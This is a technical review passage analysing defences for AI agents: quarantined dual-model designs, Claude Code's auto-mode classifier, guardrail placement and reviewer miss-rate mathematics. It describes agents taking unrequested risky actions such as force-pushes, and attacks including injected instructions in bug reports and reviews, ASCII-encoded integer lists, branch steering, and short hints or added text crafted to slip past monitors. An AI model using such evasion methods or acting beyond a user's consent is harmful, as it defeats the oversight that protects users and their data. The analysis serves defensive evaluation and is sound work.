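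The bug-fixing agent repairs software from a written report. Its quarantined agent reads the report and a read-only copy of the code, then returns the number of the faulty file in a standard listing and the numbers of the faulty lines. The privileged agent has to work out the repair from the code at that location, without seeing the report. The tasks were 247 real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, after a model had filtered out requests for new features. The attack added a line to the report instructing the agent to leave the bug alone and create an unrelated file, and it succeeded if the final patch contained that file.

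| Agent and model | Task success, undefended | Task success, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% |

The small gains in the first two rows amount to three purchases and one meeting, which could easily be chance. The shopping test also doesn't measure whether two numbers preserve what a shopper would want to learn from reviews. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some, but WebShop scores a purchase by whether it fits the requested features and price. An agent could therefore do well while ignoring the reviews altogether.

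In the calendar test, the secret code was in the event descriptions, so the result of zero applies only to those descriptions. The agent's replies still reveal when the user is free, and someone who proposed one slot after another could work out much of the user's week. Whether that is a leak depends partly on the definition. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, attributes a disclosure to an injection only if an honest request could not also have revealed the information, and by that standard the free hours would not count.

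The bug-fixing agent fixed about 70% fewer bugs with the defence. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the agent not seeing the bug report, which is plausible because a line number shows where a fault is but not what the program should have done. The comparison may also be uneven, because they appear to have scored the defended agent on reports that contained the injection. A quarantined agent that obeyed the injected instruction to leave the bug alone could have returned a useless location.

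### How much can get through

The capacity of the channel is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it can carry. If both review scores run from 0 to 10, one review can produce 11 × 11 = 121 different pairs, and

log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits

A freely chosen ASCII character takes 7 bits, which is more than a review can transmit, so a review can't pass on an order to visit another page. But a competitor can still make the product look bad with a review that transmits a support score of 0 and a relevance of 10.

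Twenty reviews would carry about 138 bits if the privileged model saw every pair of scores, enough to encode 19 characters. Using the median removes most of this capacity, provided that ordinary code computes it before the model sees any scores. With an odd number of reviews, only one pair of whole numbers from 0 to 10 reaches the model, however many reviews there are. The median also limits the effect of any single false review. If five reviews give support scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0, the mean is 6.4 but the median is still 8. An attacker who writes three of the five reviews controls the median, but Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews of a product contain no injection. They also pass on the number of reviews so that the agent can be wary of a product with only one or two.

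Lists of integers need more care than single values because they can easily encode text. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot carry an instruction, but their definition permits any whole number, and the bug-fixing agent passes a list of them. The list [112, 97, 121] could be three faulty lines, but it also spells "pay" in ASCII, a code that language models can decode easily. A long enough list could spell out a whole sentence. The privileged agent would still have to detect the code and follow the sentence, and nothing in the tests suggests that it did. But the argument that typed values leave no room for an instruction is much safer if the developer limits the size of each number and the length of each list. Five line numbers between 1 and 1,000 carry at most about 50 bits, or seven ASCII characters.

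*Trident* (2026), a later design with separate models for planning, reading and writing policy, builds this accounting into the system. Ordinary software counts each typed answer as the logarithm of the number of values it could take. It also counts the length of any list whose length the schema doesn't fix, and stops revealing answers when a budget runs out. A second budget covers signals such as whether a call failed. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, and all else about the run is equal, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) ways the run could go. The paper includes a machine-checked version of the proof.

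A total of 6.9 bits allows at most 121 courses of events, but realistic tasks need far more bits. The median run on *Trident*'s own benchmark used between 19 and 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and 19 bits allow over 500,000 courses of events. The bit budgets were too large to stop anything in the main tests, so the good results there came from hiding the text, rules on actions and user approval. Counting bits is a good way to find a careless schema but a poor measure of harm, since one bit is enough to choose between paying and not paying.

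### False data in a valid field

Jacob and colleagues claim protection only against injected instructions, which get a model to carry out a stranger's command. Their claim doesn't cover false data, which leads the model to carry out the user's own command on wrong facts. They give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media, where an attacker floods the site with negative posts about a company. They call this "arguably distinct from prompt injection" and accept that it can still do harm.

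The distinction partly disappears at the boundary between the two agents. The privileged agent receives the same support score of 0 whether the quarantined agent misread a review, correctly read a dishonest one, or obeyed one that ordered it to answer 0. Dongol's formal model similarly describes the Dual LLM pattern as one in which an injection can only corrupt an answer. The defence therefore turns a hijacking into a false report, and the damage depends on what the privileged agent does with that report.

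*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) named "branch steering" attacks, which change what an agent perceives so that it takes a harmful path already in its plan, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on agents that operate websites. The attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 against a version of CaMeL with branching plans. Separating the models made almost no difference because the attacker no longer needed to give an instruction.

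Zingrillo and colleagues reduced the number to zero by fixing in advance what each branch of the plan could do, including which sites it could contact and, where a description of the site was available, which values it could send. Their system kept 97% of its success on tasks without an attack. It limits what the agent can do when it acts on a false belief, but does not check whether the belief is true.

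For a shopping agent, false data is probably the more common danger. A plausible complaint may serve a competitor as well as a fake safety alert, and *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell fake reviews from real ones. Asking the quarantined agent to ignore the fakes is therefore unlikely to work. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) warns that repeated reviews can distort an agent's ranking even when they contain no facts about the product. Sellers can influence the agent too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changing prices, ratings and the order of products shifted AI shoppers' choices greatly and predictably. The Berkeley design quarantines only the reviews, so the privileged agent still reads the seller's description directly, and a dishonest seller could put an instruction there.

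The email assistant would have the same problem with a forged rent demand. Typed fields would keep out any instruction hidden in the demand, but, as with strict mode, the payee and amount could be valid even if the user didn't owe the money. To catch the forgery, the assistant would need to check the demand against a source the sender cannot edit, such as the lease.

### When the task needs words

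These systems still carry free text. In the calendar agent, the meeting description bypasses the privileged agent and goes straight into the user's diary. It may include a link to a fraudulent login page, which the user has good reason to click because their own assistant created the event. If another agent reads the diary the next morning, any text hidden in the description enters that agent's context and can act as an ordinary injection. *Trident* guards against this by treating anything written by earlier agent tasks as untrusted.

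An opaque variable is more dangerous in a field that decides where something goes, as Bob's address showed. Hiding the contents from the privileged agent doesn't help there, because the email tool will still use them. A developer has to decide which fields can accept opaque values. *Trident*'s example policy allows a payment amount to come from the text of an invoice, up to a cap, but requires the account number to come from the company's own supplier records.

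OpenAI recommends a similar design in its guide to building agents, in which the steps of a workflow pass each other fixed fields instead of free text that could carry instructions. It adds that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove, this risk". That describes a whole deployment more fairly than the zeros in the Berkeley table, which hold for one kind of attack on text the developer chose to quarantine.

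Some tasks need sentences, and bug fixing seems to be one of them. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, returns to bug fixing and lets the model that reads the bug report send the acting model a written hint of at most 100 characters at each step. A second check blocks hints that appear to contain injections. With GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs, the agent fixed 62.5%, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent and none for a version that allowed no communication. The simple attacks, which had succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended agent, all failed.

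This design gives up the guarantee and relies instead on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to be long, so 100 characters should be too few. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising short malicious hints and ordering the reading model to copy them out, which it did every time. In 57 of the 232 tasks, at least one such hint got past the check, and in 11 of those the acting model carried out the attacker's command, an attack success rate of 4.7%. When they ran the 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never worked again. But an attacker who can file many bug reports would need only one to succeed.

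## A model that reviews an agent's actions: Claude Code's auto mode

The Berkeley method requires a developer to decide beforehand which values an agent may receive, and it was a poor fit for bug fixing. A programming agent acts largely through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the user's account can. No list of permitted values covers them all, and whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) is routine if the user named that branch, but it may destroy a colleague's work if the user only said "clean up".

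Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve most commands before it ran them. Auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a second model, called the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

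### Approval prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They probably read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Anthropic says that after enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

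Many users have also switched off some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is little or no review.

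*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Before the reviewer's release, OpenAI saw the same habits among its internal users, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python".

### What the classifier reads

Some actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order, with a few exceptions:

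1. It applies the user's own written rules, which can allow an action, block it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python commands.
2. It approves read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory, since the user can review those edits later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

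The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because they might contain a persuasive argument for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the results because they can contain text written by strangers. In the earlier example of an invoice with new bank details, a classifier of this kind would see the user's request to pay the bills and a transfer to an account the user never mentioned. It would not see the invoice, so text in the invoice could not convince it that the transfer was legitimate.

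The drawback is that the classifier cannot see where values came from. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic also tested other inputs. The classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also read Claude's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

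When Claude hands part of a task to another agent, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, each action during the work, and the work as a whole at the end. If the final review finds a problem, Claude still receives the second agent's report, with a warning attached.

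In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and generates a single token, yes or no. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. The model then rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. A separate probe scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection.

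### What it blocks, and what happens next

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose. By default, it trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories linked to it. The default rules block running code straight from a download, sending sensitive data outside, deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. They allow Claude to install software the project already lists as a requirement.

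A user can lift most of these blocks, but only by describing the action specifically. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. The user cannot override a few rules, including the built-in one against sending private data out. The classifier also enforces the user's own prohibitions, so "don't push" blocks a push that the defaults would allow. However, it finds these prohibitions by rereading the conversation at every check, so one can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

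After a block, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually leads to only one retry. This makes a cautious classifier much more tolerable. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at that point, since there may be nobody to ask, but it now refuses the action and lets Claude continue. Claude Code also refuses the action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

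### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March.

| Test set | Origin | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls | employees' ordinary work | false-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
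| 1,000 attempts to send data out | generated for the test | miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrong blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 permitted calls, but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most realistic of the miss rates. However, it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also include only those that somebody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

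In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to force-push.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ambiguity deliberately in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but left open what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode had a miss rate of 81.0%, partly because 36.8% of the actions belonged to a category that it allows without review. On the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's to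 the different workload and see no contradiction. They ran the test in April, so it does not cover Anthropic's later changes.

Some of those changes came from a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, though these figures include attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

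Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was 0.09% when the same models ran with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when that model had full access and 5.83% of the time under a version of Codex's Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced. In August 2026, Cyber Security News reported that a researcher's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had worked in 60% to 80% of attempts in a limited lab test. The absence of successful attacks in 72 fixed scenarios is therefore weak evidence that auto mode would stop a newly designed attack.

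### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's most direct comparison of auto mode with human review involved 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

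The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a tired human to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment is good evidence about people who click through prompts, but it probably understates what a careful owner would catch. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer working on a live database has much more reason to read each command. The study also gives no data on false blocks, because it reports decisions only on dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

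Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, which are likely to be much worse than average.

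OpenAI's Codex uses a reviewer differently. It runs most actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access, and the reviewer judges only those that need to leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal traffic that users had approved. Using the second figure to measure false blocks assumes that the users were right to approve those requests, which is questionable if users approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantees and does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

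In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, an application of least privilege.

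### Where the check sits

Auto mode can stop a command because it acts after the agent proposes the command and before the command runs. Earlier guardrails such as Meta's Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails were developed around conversation, where the main concern is what a user asks and what a chatbot answers. An agent can do harm between the request and the answer. Suppose the email assistant sends a client's medical details to a stranger and then tells its user, "Done." A filter on the user's request and the final answer would find nothing wrong with either.

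AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes this gap in Amazon's own product. Bedrock Guardrails checks the model's prompt and response, but the agent then passes arguments to a tool without a further check, and the tool may return text from anywhere. AWS adds checks on incoming messages, on a tool's arguments before the call, and on the tool's result before it reaches the agent. The check on arguments can cancel the call.

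A well-placed check also needs the right information. AWS's sample code sends each text argument to the filter separately, without the user's request. The filter could find an account number in the body of an email but could not determine whether the user wanted to send it. The sample also skips numbers, so for the `transfer` tool the filter would check the payee but not the amount. A developer would need a separate rule for the daily cap, and AWS recommends combining its filters with fixed checks.

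OpenAI's Agents SDK, its software for building agents, has tool guardrails that run before and after a call. They can allow the call, replace it with a rejection message or stop the whole run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they apply only to function tools, which developers define in code. They do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files, which are among the most powerful an agent can have. Input guardrails run alongside the model by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail detects a problem. Developers can set the guardrail to finish before the model starts. OpenAI does not include a reviewer like Codex's in applications made with the SDK, so developers who want one have to build it themselves.

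A developer might try to fill these gaps with a free, ready-made model. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten prompt injection detectors on data closer to what agents handle. The detectors had to flag 11,250 attacks hidden in emails and 22,550 hidden in tables, and let through 11,248 harmless prompts. The table shows four of the detectors. Its last column is calculated from the published precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and the size of each set.

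| Detector | Attacks missed in emails | Attacks missed in tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4% | 6% | about 26% |
| Deepset | under 1% | under 1% | about 56% |
| Sentinel | 18% | 98% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 42% | 96% | about 25% |

Mozilla.ai judged PIGuard the most consistent detector, but it flagged a quarter of the harmless text, which would make it hard to use on every email. The rate may be different for emails and tables, because the harmless items were all ordinary prompts. Sentinel caught most attacks in emails but almost none in tables, so a developer who had tested it only on emails would have badly overestimated it.

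Two small general-purpose judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, did worse at judging function calls. Mozilla.ai gave them 13,054 examples and asked whether each call was relevant, had enough arguments and named a real function. FlowJudge scored 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38 on F1, which combines precision and the share of cases found, and where 1 is perfect. Worked examples raised FlowJudge's score to 0.5, but agreement between its runs was only about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Neither model was built for this task, and newer guardrails now exist. The questions were also easier than auto mode's, because they did not include whether the user had authorised the action.

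### Another user's repository

Error rates depend on the actions, rules and users involved. Anthropic measured its 0.4% error rate on its own employees' use, and the people who wrote the rules may be unusually familiar with those employees' repositories and services. For a new user, the classifier treats only the working directory and its remotes as trusted, so it will block routine pushes to the company's other repositories until someone lists them as trusted. Settings can also raise the miss rate. If a user writes a personal list of blocking rules and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults, that list's built-in rules, including the one against force-pushing, no longer apply.

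The standard for a correct decision has also changed. In March, the default rules blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. The default rules in the current documentation allow them, subject to checks on their content. The model behind the classifier has changed as well, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the 17% figure is evidence about an earlier version of the product.

How users word their requests matters because most of the misses Anthropic examined involved consent. A request that names the branch to delete gives the classifier something definite to check, while "tidy this up" is closer to the conditions in which Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81%. How often the agent attempts something dangerous matters just as much. At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would let through about one dangerous action a year if the agent attempted six, and about ten if it attempted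 sixty.

Counts of blocks are hard to interpret without checking what was blocked. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, so a classifier that stopped nothing dangerous could produce a similar count. Some users have added their own limits. A cloud engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production systems, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

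A team can get a more relevant figure by collecting dangerous actions from its own logs, labelling them by hand and running the classifier on them under its own settings. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if the classifier blocked all of 30 such actions, the true miss rate could still be close to 10%.

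## What a reviewer's error rates predict: an experiment with 23 models

A miss rate describes a single decision, but an agent may propose dozens of actions in a task, face two guardrails, or try something else after a block. Shawn Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?*, the source of the email assistant and its three policies, works out what error rates imply in these situations. Ray acknowledges that most of the mathematics is standard. He tested 23 models as reviewers, which are model-based guardrails that score how risky an action looks, and then ran a small agent with some of them reviewing its actions.

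### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Suppose a reviewer gives every action a low, medium or high risk score, with the invented shares below.

| Score | Share of forbidden actions | Share of permitted actions | False blocks per forbidden action caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 7 |

A guardrail that blocks only high scores has a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 5%. If it also blocks medium scores, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false-block rate rises to 30%. The developer can get rates in between by blocking some medium scores at random. For example, blocking half of them gives a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 17.5%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate.

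No rule that uses only these scores can do better than the curve. As the last column of the table shows, each percentage point of forbidden actions caught adds 0.08 points of false blocks among the high scores, 0.83 among the medium and 7 among the low. Blocking the high scores first, then the medium, then the low therefore gives the fewest false blocks for any miss rate. Neyman and Pearson proved the general version of this result in 1933. A wrapper that rescales the score or moves the threshold can only reach another point on the curve, or a worse one.

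Giving a reviewer new information can improve the curve. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical proposed calls. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorised version it came from the output of a tool. A reviewer that reads only the call can't tell the two apart. When the reviewers could also see the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model mostly failed to use the source, giving both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

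*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a score that measures how far an action depends on outside text rather than on the user's request. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent has to look up her account number, the payment depends on outside text even though the user authorised it. In 24 constructed cases, a threshold high enough to flag no authorised actions missed 62.5% or 75% of the unauthorised ones, depending on which model computed the score. Lower thresholds caught more unauthorised actions but also flagged legitimate payments.

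### Risk over a whole task

Let q be the probability that a proposed action is forbidden, β the miss rate, and H the number of actions in the task. At each step, a forbidden action gets through with probability qβ, so the step is free of misses with probability 1 − qβ. If the steps are independent, all H of them are free of misses with probability (1 − qβ)^H. The risk of at least one miss is therefore

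R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If a reviewer misses 5% of forbidden actions and an agent attempts 20 of them, the risk that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each of the 20 actions instead has a one-in-ten chance of being forbidden, the risk is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To keep the risk at 1% over 20 forbidden actions, a developer can solve the formula for β, which gives a maximum miss rate of about one in 2,000.

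The formula assumes that every action has the same chance of being forbidden, whatever came before it, and that the reviewer's errors at different steps are unrelated. It also assumes that a block does not change what the agent proposes next.

The second assumption matters a lot. A reviewer that sees 20 nearly identical transfers will probably make the same mistake on all of them or on none. If it always does, the risk of at least one miss over 20 forbidden actions is 5% instead of 64%, but any task with a miss has 20 of them. Errors can also be spread so evenly that every task contains exactly one, which makes the risk 100%. The only upper limit on the risk that holds however the errors are related is H × q × β, the expected number of misses.

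Attacks also tend to come in clusters. Suppose one task in ten is under attack from start to finish and the others contain nothing forbidden. The average q is still 0.1, but the risk is now 64% in the attacked tasks and zero in the others. That makes the overall risk 6.4%, but an average doesn't describe either kind of task.

### Two reviewers that miss the same things

How much a second reviewer lowers the miss rate depends on whether it misses the same actions as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of forbidden actions, and the guardrail blocks an action if either reviewer flags it. Of 1,000 forbidden actions, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's errors are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so the pair misses 1% of all forbidden actions. But if the same actions are hard for both reviewers, the second misses all 100 and the pair still misses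 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two rates of 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two model reviewers each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone. When the rules were paired with one of the same reviewers, both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

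Using a second reviewer from another company seems to help little. In Yang's data, misses overlapped about as much between reviewers from different companies as between reviewers from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a broader comparison, found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually accurate. A stronger second reviewer may therefore add less than expected from its own miss rate.

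Rules are not a dependable second layer either. They missed 52.9% of actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud permissions. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any set of three model reviewers had let through. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt to the checks, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

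The miss rate also depended on how referrals to a human were counted. One reviewer referred 47 of the 560 forbidden actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The second figure applies to an agent that runs overnight with nobody to answer, unless the software holds the action until morning.

Extra layers also add false blocks. If two reviewers each stop 5% of permitted actions, the pair stops between 5% and 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate measurements that a stack of seven chatbot safeguards would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in their test, but it refused 83%. The test used requests that safeguards easily mistake for harmful ones, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. The gap is still a reason to test the whole stack.

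### The test of 23 models

Ray gave each of the 23 models the same 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. Ray counted the 97 ordinary user requests as permitted and the 35 attackers' goals as forbidden. In the standard prompt, Ray asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the action was to break a policy on safety, security, privacy, authorisation or money.

The results are given as AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reviewer has an AUC of 1. The 23 models ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

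Larger models were not reliably better. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest score, while Gemma-2-9B, about the same size, reached 0.813. None of the other 22 models was clearly better than Gemma after Ray corrected for the number of comparisons. The models may still differ, because with 132 items the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would have taken between 269 and 1,977 items, depending on the pair. Averaging the scores of three models gave 0.839, against 0.814 for the best of the three, but that gain is also too small to mean much here.

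The labels limit what the test can show. The test counted an item as forbidden because it came from an attacker, but the models saw only the instruction, without its source or any earlier events. Some attackers' goals read like ordinary requests, so a low score for one of these may be a sensible answer to the question the model received. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from missing information rather than poor judgement.

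AUC also averages over all thresholds, but a developer has to choose one. Three models with an AUC near 0.81 had visibly different curves in the region with few false blocks. Developers can't tell much about a product's performance from its label, either. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 54% of the attackers' goals while flagging 10% of the user requests. On a set of 60 agent actions that included destructive commands and policy breaches, it caught 85% at a similar false-block rate.

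### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants a miss rate of at most 5% can choose the threshold by conformal calibration, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The method starts from a set of labelled forbidden actions that the reviewer has scored.

Suppose the developer has n labelled forbidden actions. If the next forbidden action comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. If the developer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest labelled score, the reviewer misses the new action only if its score ranks among the lowest k, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1). To keep the probability of a miss at or below a target δ, the developer uses the largest k for which k/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

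Ray repeatedly split the AgentDojo items in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Each half had 17 or 18 forbidden items. With 17, the smallest risk the method can guarantee without blocking everything is 1/18, or 5.6%. At a 5% target, all 23 models therefore had to block every item, as would a much better model. The method needs at least 19 forbidden examples to guarantee 5% without blocking everything.

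At a target miss rate of 10%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score that any forbidden example received, and a single innocent-looking example can lower it. With this threshold, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the forbidden items but blocked 78.0% of the permitted ones. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of the forbidden items, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the result does not confirm that it met the target.

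A reviewer can wrongly block far fewer permitted actions when they are easier to tell apart from forbidden ones. On the separate set of 60 agent actions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 10% target missed 6.4% of forbidden actions and wrongly blocked about 3% of permitted ones. The 78% for Gemma comes from one reviewer, one small set of examples and one way of labelling them.

Long tasks need many more examples. To hold the risk at 5% over 20 actions, the developer can divide the target by 20, which gives 0.25% per action and requires at least 399 labelled forbidden actions. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, so 19 tasks could be enough. But those tasks must resemble whole tasks in deployment, including how their actions follow one another.

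The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a miss rate above the target. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a stricter form, in which the risk stays below the target with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the draw of the calibration data. "Certified at 5%" could mean either guarantee, so a developer should check which one applies.

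Both forms require future actions to come from the same population as the labelled ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of calibrated checks on tool calls, found that the guarantee did not hold for a set of tools left out of the calibration. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which covers language tasks rather than agent actions, fixed thresholds exceeded their risk target in 15 of 25 settings when the data drifted over time, and in 14 of 16 runs on a different dataset.

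An attacker can cause such a change deliberately. In Ray's test, adding one short text to the reviewer's input raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 models by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### The 949-episode reruns

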